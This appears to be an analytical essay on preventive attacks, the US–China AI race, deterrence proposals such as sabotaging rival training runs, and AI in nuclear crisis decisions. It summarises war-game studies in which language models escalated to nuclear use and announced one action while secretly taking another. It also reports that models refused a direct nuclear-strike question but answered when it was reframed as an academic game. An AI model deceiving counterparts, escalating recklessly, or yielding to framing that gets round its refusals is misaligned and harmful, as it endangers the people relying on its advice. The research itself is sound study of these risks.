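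Attacks that governments considered but did not carry out are harder to count, because many plans stay secret. Fuhrmann's survey describes at least ten pairs of states in which leaders or officials of one wanted or considered a strike on the other's programme, but no strike followed. The pairs include Egypt and Israel in 1967, India and Pakistan in the 1980s, and the United States and North Korea in 1994. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant, but India called it off at the last minute. The three cases between great powers, if China counts as one, all ended without an attack.

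*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) found in a statistical analysis that a strike was more likely when the two states had fought before, when their interests diverged and when the target was an autocracy. The 2009 version found that the risk of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter attackers. This is hard to reconcile with Fuhrmann's account of individual cases, in which the United States spared China and North Korea partly because it feared the military consequences, and India feared condemnation. The analysis also covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it cannot show how governments weigh the risk of nuclear retaliation.

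*Unfair Fights* offers a theoretical reason why weaker states are at greater risk. It argues that a large initial gap in power makes preventive conflict more likely, partly because the gap affects the costs of war, and that the approach to equality is less dangerous than many scholars have thought. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in a single raid that killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, but no raid of that size could have ended the Soviet nuclear programme.

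Even successful raids have usually only delayed the programs they targeted. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the peacetime strikes caused modest delays, while wartime strikes did less because they often missed their targets. In 1991, for instance, the United States did not know about some of Iraq's facilities. But an earlier study by Reiter concluded that preventive attacks generally fail to delay the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

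The raid on Osiraq supports both views. It destroyed the centre of Iraq's known programme, and France refused to rebuild the reactor. But Saddam Hussein then put far more money and people into a secret effort to enrich uranium, which was well advanced by 1991. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes can make a programme secret and give the attacker a false sense of security. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that strikes worked best long before a threat was imminent, when an attacker has the least evidence and the weakest legal case.

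Fuhrmann and Kreps thought in 2012 that an attack on Iran was unlikely, because Iran had never fought a war with Israel or the United States and its facilities were widely scattered. Israel attacked in June 2025, a year after the two countries had begun striking each other directly, and the United States joined in, bombing the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. American intelligence agencies had judged that spring that Iran was not building a weapon, although it was enriching uranium far beyond civilian needs. From Debs and Monteiro's argument, one would expect such ambiguity before a preventive attack.

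President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the sites. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. International inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, in a much wider campaign that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The second campaign is a poor test of what strikes on nuclear sites can achieve, because the attackers were also trying to destroy Iran's missiles and weaken its government. But it began only eight months after the first, which suggests that neither attacker thought the earlier strikes had removed the threat.

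## Whether an AI race would give states a reason to attack

A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead through AGI might attack the rival's AI programme while it still can, because of the same commitment problem that lies behind preventive war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this argument against people who want the United States to race. Those people assume that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states put their survival first. On the same assumptions, China would have strong reason to fear the United States winning the race. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race would raise the risk of great-power war.

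### When an attack would look worthwhile

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, studied the danger that an AI race could lead to a preventive attack. They wrote it for RAND, an American research organisation. In their framework, the pressure to attack depends on how large a shift in power leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. They count it as conflict if a stronger rival makes excessive demands without fighting.

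A rough formula shows how these considerations fit together. An attack looks worthwhile if

q · s · L > C,

where q is the chance, in the leaders' view, that the rival will gain a decisive lead, s is the chance that an attack would stop it, L is the loss they expect if it succeeds, and C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Suppose, with invented figures, that s is 0.4, L is 50 and C is 11. Leaders who put q at 0.3 expect an attack to save them 6, which is less than it costs, so they hold back. Leaders who put q at 0.8 expect it to save them 16, so they attack. The rival's programme could be exactly the same in both cases. Leaders who think conflict is inevitable are also more likely to attack, because they expect a larger loss from waiting and think they will have to fight anyway.

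The final version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, gives beliefs the same importance. According to the passages Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430*, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages. The danger is greater if they also expect the change to come quickly and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind may think it has time to catch up.

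Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios and judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. This is plausible because a state that already had AGI would know its value, and its new power might make an attack easier and retaliation less frightening. A state that was behind would have to attack a stronger opponent based on a forecast of AGI's value. Even so, the United States let its nuclear monopoly lapse without attacking.

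Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, points out that teaching political leaders how powerful AI may become, though it seems sensible, could also make them more willing to attack. The RAND paper suggests making attacks less effective by spreading AI development across many well-protected data centres. In the example above, halving s to 0.2 would reduce the expected benefit from 16 to 8, so even the more frightened leaders would not attack.

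### Why AGI might not defeat nuclear deterrence

James Fearon, who developed the bargaining model of war, doubts that AGI would shift power between nuclear-armed states as much as people fear. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AGI could cancel the effects of nuclear weapons only if it made a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence possible, and he expects neither.

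A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation under realistic conditions. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is only 37 percent. If the true figure for each launcher is 90 percent, some will almost certainly survive. Without realistic tests, even a superhuman planner could not reliably tell which figure was right.

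The defender can also make an attack harder by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks, or hiding weapons at sea or even inside the attacker's country. Fearon relays a suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, countries could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Baikal and Superior, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. A cyberattack might disable a country's command system, but he thinks the effect would be temporary unless the attacker then destroyed the weapons or overthrew the government.

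Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the sensors that track them. Even a defence that stopped every missile would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. It could be smuggled in, as huge quantities of drugs already are in well-guarded countries, or an undersea drone could carry it into a port. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

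If Fearon is right, the wealth that AGI might create would not allow a state to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7 percent the size of the US population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* also plays down the gains from being first, because armies adapt to each other and AGI would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victories rare. The loss L would then be smaller than many people assume. In the earlier example, even leaders who put q at 0.8 would not attack if L fell below about 34.

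Fearon's argument is strongest for conquest and weaker for lesser losses. He accepts that AGI might help China disable American forces at the start of a war over Taiwan, and that efforts to restore a weakened second-strike capability could be dangerous. Some of his countermeasures would take years, so a very sudden advance might leave one side feeling exposed for a time. He also sets aside powers such as mass mind control, because no policy could protect against an AGI that can do anything its critics imagine. Setting them aside is sensible for planning, but a frightened government might not do so.

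### Attacks based on false beliefs

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist (not the John Mueller who wrote about changing attitudes to war), argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, whether or not it is true. If they wrongly expected a rival's AI to disarm them within a year, Fearon's reasons would restrain them only if they knew those reasons and found them convincing. Karl Mueller therefore advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI will do. He doubts that the American government could manage this even if it tried, because AI companies have strong incentives to attract investors with large claims.

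There is a little evidence that such beliefs matter. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants discussed what would happen if China reached AGI before an American company. Their views of the first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China. The participants were not responsible for a real country, so the exercise is only modest evidence that leaders would behave the same way.

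Chinese leaders may not share the fears that American strategists attribute to them. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, expects China to follow American AI development closely, partly because American companies probably cannot keep it secret. But it notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Karl Mueller adds that China might be content to let the United States get there first, then copy the technology and put it to better use. An attack would hinder that plan, so China would have more reason to spy.

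He thinks a major war between great powers will remain the easiest kind of attack to deter, because the harm it would do is so obvious. Sabotage is harder to deter. A government could hack a rival's models, damage a data centre's power supply or assassinate researchers, and might hope that nobody could prove who had done it. When a government expects an attack to do it little harm in return, even a small chance of success may be enough reason to try. The leaders in the earlier example, who put q at 0.3, rejected an open attack. Covert sabotage with only a 5 percent chance of stopping the rival would still reduce their expected loss by 0.75, so they would try it if they expected to lose less than that by doing so.

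A threat to answer sabotage with sabotage may not deter it either, since a state that is losing the race might accept the loss of its own programme to stop a rival's better one. Attacks small enough to hide will usually do less damage, but the victim may still discover who was responsible and retaliate. War seems more likely to start this way than with a sudden missile attack on data centres.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

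In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that the threat of sabotage could help keep the peace. They called the idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project. They might begin by secretly corrupting a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, and go as far as bombing data centres. Since every state would expect this response, none would make the attempt. The threat is also meant to discourage projects whose developers might lose control of their own AI.

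Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats several objections from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Mazarr does not find the threat to attack credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and spies are unlikely to know when a rival has reached such a point. A state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck might be able to block their attack, which gives it a reason to hurry. Both sides would watch each other nervously, in what Mazarr calls "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

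He also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading. Mutual assured destruction was fairly stable because neither superpower could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on states being ready to strike first.

The objection about hundreds of targets applies less to covert sabotage, which needs no missiles. However, a state can copy its code and store it elsewhere, so sabotage may only delay a project. MAIM depends on attacks that are damaging enough to stop a programme but too limited to start a war, and it is unclear whether such attacks exist.

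Game theory also gives some reason to worry about sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they both cooperated. In the model, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Shared dangers, such as the misuse of AI, could make cooperation possible.

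Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that two countries are likely to accelerate when both think the advantage of being first outweighs the risks of haste. But their model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI first and that both agree about the risks and benefits. Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is a trust dilemma, in which each country would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. The models cannot settle this disagreement, because each model's conclusions follow from the gains and losses it assumes.

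Mazarr's own proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", would replace the threat of attack with promises not to attack each other's AI programmes. He knows that promises alone would not be enough, so the United States would also gather better intelligence about Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and protect its data centres and the rest of society against attack. Karl Mueller and David Frelinger propose something similar in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026). They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster however the race develops, rather than to win it or slow it down.

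Protecting data centres has an advantage over MAIM because it makes an attack less useful without threatening anyone. But it is expensive, and companies may resist measures that slow their work. If the protection succeeds, a rival can no longer count on being able to stop a dangerous project, which may make it more afraid. Karl Mueller acknowledges that a country cannot make its AI programme as safe as possible from attack and also reassure a rival by leaving the programme vulnerable.

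### Promises of restraint

A leading state could also try to convince its rivals that it would not use its advantage to destroy them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States might do this even if it obtained AI that would let it easily overwhelm other countries. They argue that the United States would also benefit from avoiding a war, so reassuring its adversaries would not simply be a concession to them. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to give itself the best chance of winning.

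Such a commitment is hard to make believable. A public promise works only if even an aggressive government would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and the gains from overwhelming power might be enormous. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Intentions can also change if a new president takes office or if gaining so much power makes the same leaders more ambitious. Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to abuse its lead. Their suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, and using hardware to keep models from having certain capabilities. Other suggestions depend on technology that does not yet exist.

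Restraint is easier to demonstrate when a rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy others. Suppose a rival sees an 80 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 90 percent chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 90 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy others. The overall chance of destruction is about 65 percent. In the earlier example, attacking is the better choice when that chance is above 55 percent, so this rival would attack. If American reassurance lowered only the last figure, to 70 percent, the overall chance would fall to about 50 percent and the rival would hold back. Imperfect promises could therefore prevent a war, particularly if rivals expect any American lead to be temporary.

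The government would also have to make promises about companies it does not own, because a promise that covered only the armed forces might do little to reassure Beijing. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program beat the best human players at Go, to the power of the American state.

### Whether a faster race is safer

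Sarah Kreps, who studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Matthew Fuhrmann, thinks the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when each government has to guess how far the other has got and what it intends. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers understood each other poorly and had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten the uncertain period if governments could follow each other's progress through signs such as published test results and the amount of computing power in use. She also expects AGI to help leaders foresee how a rival will react.

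Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous. The superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence, hold talks and set up hotlines. If AI could change the military balance within weeks or months, a government might feel it had to strike before it understood what was happening. Competition also encourages companies to cut corners. Brundage notes that in 2025 outside experts often had only days or weeks to test a new model, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months.

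A shorter race is safer only if the risk of attack in each year does not rise too much. If the uncertain period lasts 20 years and carries a 2 percent risk of attack each year, the total risk is about 33 percent. If racing cuts the period to five years but raises the yearly risk to 8 percent, the total is about 34 percent, so the shorter period is no safer. Nobody has measured either yearly risk, and Kreps and Brundage disagree mainly about how much racing would raise it.

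Kreps's argument also depends on openness, which a race discourages. She concedes that AI progress can't be seen and counted the way missiles can, and that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors, point out that military and civilian AI look much the same. Inspections thorough enough to tell them apart could reveal secrets that both governments want to keep. Brundage is more hopeful, because the most advanced AI needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can track. Tracking them would show roughly how much computing a country can do, but it is harder to find out what the country is using it for.

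Brundage wants countries to agree on safety standards and enforce them with trade penalties or, in extreme cases, the threat of military action. He distinguishes such enforcement from preventive attack because the target would have broken a clear rule. A country under attack might not see the difference, especially if it had never accepted the rule.

### The race in late 2026

AI has advanced quickly since these authors wrote. By December 2026, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. Brundage had predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Computers have not reached that point, but his forecast looks much closer to correct than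 Kreps's assumption that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Karl Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought it would then take more than a few years to spread through economies and armies.

The uncertain period may therefore be shorter than Kreps expected, which is good news according to her argument. But the leading companies have stronger models they have not released, so the openness she assumed is less evident.

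Rapid AI progress probably makes leaders more likely to believe that a rival could gain a decisive lead, but it does much less to weaken Fearon's argument. No government can test a disarming strike against a real enemy's submarines the way a computer can check a mathematical proof step by step. Progress has also been uneven, which fits Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive in some fields long before others. He reported early in 2026 that Chinese experts did not seem to expect a sudden strategic defeat, and that they thought putting AI to use was as important as having the best model.

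The best Chinese models are some months behind the American ones, despite American restrictions on chip exports. Vaynman and Volpe predicted that neither country would have a long lead, and that uncertainty about how long a lead would last would discourage dramatic action. A few months is very little time to turn a better model into new weapons, train forces to use them and defeat a nuclear-armed rival. Such a short lead also gives a country with a monopoly little time to attack before its rival catches up, which makes the scenario that most worried Burdette and Demelash less likely.

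A short lead is less reassuring if AI speeds up its own development. If the leading country's AI made its research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. AI already does a growing share of the leading companies' research, though their rivals use it too. If the lead began to widen quickly, the country behind might have only months to decide whether it could still catch up.

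## How AI could change decisions in a crisis

AI could make war between great powers more or less likely even if no government attacks a rival's AI programme. Military staffs already use AI to analyse intelligence and suggest targets. In a future crisis, it could affect how soon leaders learn of a threat, how much they trust the warning and which responses they consider.

### What militaries use AI for

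The American, Chinese and Russian militaries are adding AI to their conventional forces and their nuclear command-and-control systems, according to Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). They want to handle more information faster, which the Pentagon expects to bring a "decision advantage". Governments publish little about their nuclear systems, so it is hard to tell how far this has gone there. The Arms Control Association, which publishes Arms Control Today, lists nuclear command only as a potential use of AI in its fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

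Conventional military uses of AI are easier to see. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) mentions intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, and command and control, and points to the use of AI tools in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. The American military's Maven software, for instance, picks out possible targets in drone and satellite images, and some Ukrainian drones can follow a target after jamming cuts the link to their operator.

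In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role to a key role on the battlefield. He cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). His remark is better evidence of how Beijing sees American forces than of how the strikes worked.

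### Warnings and decision time

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. If AI cut the time needed to check a warning from ten minutes to two, leaders would have eight more minutes to think. But AI may also speed up the attacks and counterattacks they have to think about. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

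*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that AI-generated disinformation will make de-escalation harder, but adds that better warning and communication tools could offset or even reverse the damage. No crisis between nuclear powers has yet tested these forecasts.

More accurate warnings could increase the risk of a mistaken launch if leaders came to trust them too much. Suppose an old system produces one serious false alarm a year. Leaders know its faults and would launch after only one false alarm in a thousand, so the risk of a mistaken launch is 0.1 percent a year. If a new AI system produces one false alarm every ten years, but leaders trust it enough to launch after one in fifty, the risk doubles to 0.2 percent a year.

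Arms Control Today warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. This bias can be deadly even with older kinds of automation. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after its software classified the plane as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. Stanislav Petrov also had only minutes in 1983, but he doubted his system's warning.

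AI could also cause alarms that nobody can trace to a decision. A program that interfered with a nuclear command network might have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or come under a third party's control. The country under attack might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the interference. AsiaOne describes a scenario from Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in which one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates.

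Some governments might want less human control. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. This is a version of Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", in which software is the source of the chance. If so, a government that wanted to make its rival back down would have a reason to automate the decisions that the rival most wants a person to make.

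### Testing plans before a crisis

AI may be more useful before a crisis, when staff have time to question its answers. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay describes using language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to explore possible wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030. He supplies the model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, requires it to weigh escalation against restraint, and repeats the exercise hundreds of times.

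Nuclear use in these simulations tended to occur when a side was about to lose the conventional war, even if its survival as a state was not at stake. It usually stayed limited, and stalemate was more common than victory. Keay reached similar conclusions from exercises with human players, which lends the simulation results some support. But he also chose what the model read, so the two methods were not fully independent.

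He presents the simulations as a way to find possible paths to escalation, not to predict which one a war will take. Used this way, a model could help planners notice that a plan works only if the rival backs down. It could also offer a second reading of the evidence when a staff has settled on one interpretation, as MacArthur's staff did in Korea in 1950. Whether that reading would be better depends on how well models judge an opponent under pressure. Researchers have begun to test this by having models play the leaders.

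### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) summarizes the best-known early experiment, which tested five language models. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight invented countries. Every turn, each country could take up to three of 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear launch. All five models escalated in hard-to-predict ways, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on people's ratings of its answers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results from a 2025 study of 12 newer models.

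Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, built a longer game about a confrontation between two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. The 21 games had 329 turns in all.

In each turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent, then predicted the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time.

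The actions came from a ladder of 30 options. The models saw only descriptions, but each option had a hidden number.

| Option | Hidden number |
|---|---|
| Complete surrender | −95 |
| Return to the pre-crisis positions | 0 |
| All-out conventional war | 100 |
| Nuclear signalling | 125 |
| Limited nuclear use | 450 |
| Strategic nuclear threat | 850 |
| Final nuclear warning | 950 |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1,000 |

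The side that chose the higher option usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also gave each nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally moving one to three steps further up the ladder, and only the side that took the action knew this was an accident.

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, withdrawing or surrendering. The mildest action they took, a return to pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9 percent of all actions. When models de-escalated, they used less violence but made no concessions.

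Opponents seldom de-escalated when threatened. They did so after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions and 27 percent of 285 explicit threats ("if you do this, I will do that"). Payne concludes that threats more often provoked counter-escalation than compliance. The figure for explicit threats doesn't quite show that, because the other 73 percent includes opponents who carried on as before.

The models also misled each other. Claude's actions roughly matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of the escalation ladder, but in the nuclear range it usually went further than it had announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time.

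GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and reached the level of limited nuclear use in only 17 percent of all its open-ended games. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and reached that level in all eight. Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not fully explain the change, because those games also had different stories and stakes.

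GPT-5.2's opponents were slow to detect the change. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still predicted only a threat just before the strike came. A model used as an adviser could likewise describe a danger accurately and then wrongly forecast that it will not happen.

### What "95 percent" refers to

News reports used Payne's most quoted figure, 95 percent, to mean two different things. In the King's College London press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the figure refers to nuclear signalling in the headline and to tactical nuclear use in a quotation from Payne. Both meanings have a basis in the paper. At least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in all 21 games, and both sides did in 20 of them, or 95 percent. At least one side used tactical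 nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games.

The second figure may be slightly too high. Payne counts any action numbered 450 or more as tactical use, but that range includes the strategic threat at 850 and the final warning at 950, neither of which involves firing a weapon. He notes three cases where a model made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even so, most games clearly included a nuclear strike.

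The shares for individual models are lower because each counts only that model's own actions. Claude reached 450 or more in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Strategic nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated lesser nuclear actions by GPT-5.2.

### Objections to the experiment

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) praise the design of Payne's game but think people have drawn the wrong lessons from it. They consider it a category error to substitute games between models for war games, which exist to study human judgement. Games between models provide data about language models but little evidence about crises in which people make the decisions.

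Panda and Reddie also offer an explanation for the escalation. Language models learn from published writing, and the classic works on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely appear in the training data. Panda and Reddie would rather use AI to write scenarios, help human players think through an enemy's options and analyse the notes afterwards.

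The rules of Payne's game are another likely cause. A side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, and the instructions warned that a side that backed down would look weak or lose allies. In one scenario, the instructions stated that failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". The game counted a nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides launched an all-out attack on the same turn, so a side that launched alone could win. Brinkmanship depends on the danger of a disaster that both sides want to avoid, and the game largely removed that danger.

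Payne suggests that the models may also lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. His experiment cannot test this because it had no human players. An earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was worded. But that game had no nuclear options, so it cannot show whether experts would have used nuclear weapons less often than the models in Payne's game.

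### Tests of other models

Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested. The largest later study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model.

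Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so better training cannot fully explain the difference from Payne's results. Part of the difference comes from the number of decisions: Jensen and colleagues asked for one at a time, while Payne's games averaged about 31 each. If each of those 31 decisions carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it. That is half the rate Payne found, so the rules and instructions probably account for much of the rest.

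The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and in the escalation scenarios all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. For 24 percent of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Models chose a nuclear option more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent), which may partly reflect real differences in policy. The study has no human answers for comparison either.

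In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) found that the AI players' goals made a large difference. The players led two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. They avoided war when they set their own aims, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and used freer rules than Payne, so they cannot say which difference mattered.

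Other games support Payne's finding about deadlines. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports on 320 games among four models. In the basic version, 65 percent of games ended in war. When the models knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war. Letting the models communicate reduced the share to 42.5 percent.

Small changes in wording can affect an AI model's decision as much as the situation does. Several models in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Jensen and colleagues, summarizing that study, note that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (2026), Fitoussi's informal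 test of more recent models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 played both sides of the same confrontation. It struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China.

These results are a good reason not to let a language model make nuclear decisions, though none of these researchers proposes doing so. They are weaker evidence about the effects of using one as an adviser, because nobody in the experiments had to decide whether to follow its advice.

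### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said something similar, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

The pledges are statements of principle, with no agreed definition of human control and no means of checking it. A president could formally be in control while having only five minutes to approve one of three options selected by a computer. Arms Control Today therefore proposes talks on technical "firebreaks" that would block AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. It also calls on governments to give up plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, because doing so would give leaders more time to decide, however fast the software was.

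In September 2026 two members of a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts published more detailed proposals. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure. Jiang proposes banning AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and adding protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different levels of automation.

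Later that month, Xi and President Donald Trump met in Washington and reached a more modest agreement. The American account lists a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese account adds that AI must remain under human control. As Lonergan describes them, neither account includes the specific bans that Sisson and Jiang proposed.

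Lonergan argued in November that it is more useful to judge these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and could reduce the risk of accidental or inadvertent escalation. She does not consider them arms control, because they would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they include no enforcement or verification. Both governments want AI's military advantages but worry about its role in nuclear decisions. They can probably accept a channel for explaining accidents more easily than limits on the systems that might cause them.

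A hotline for AI incidents works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An AI incident might leave only minutes, so officials on both sides would need permission to say, before their leaders have met, that their side did not order an attack.
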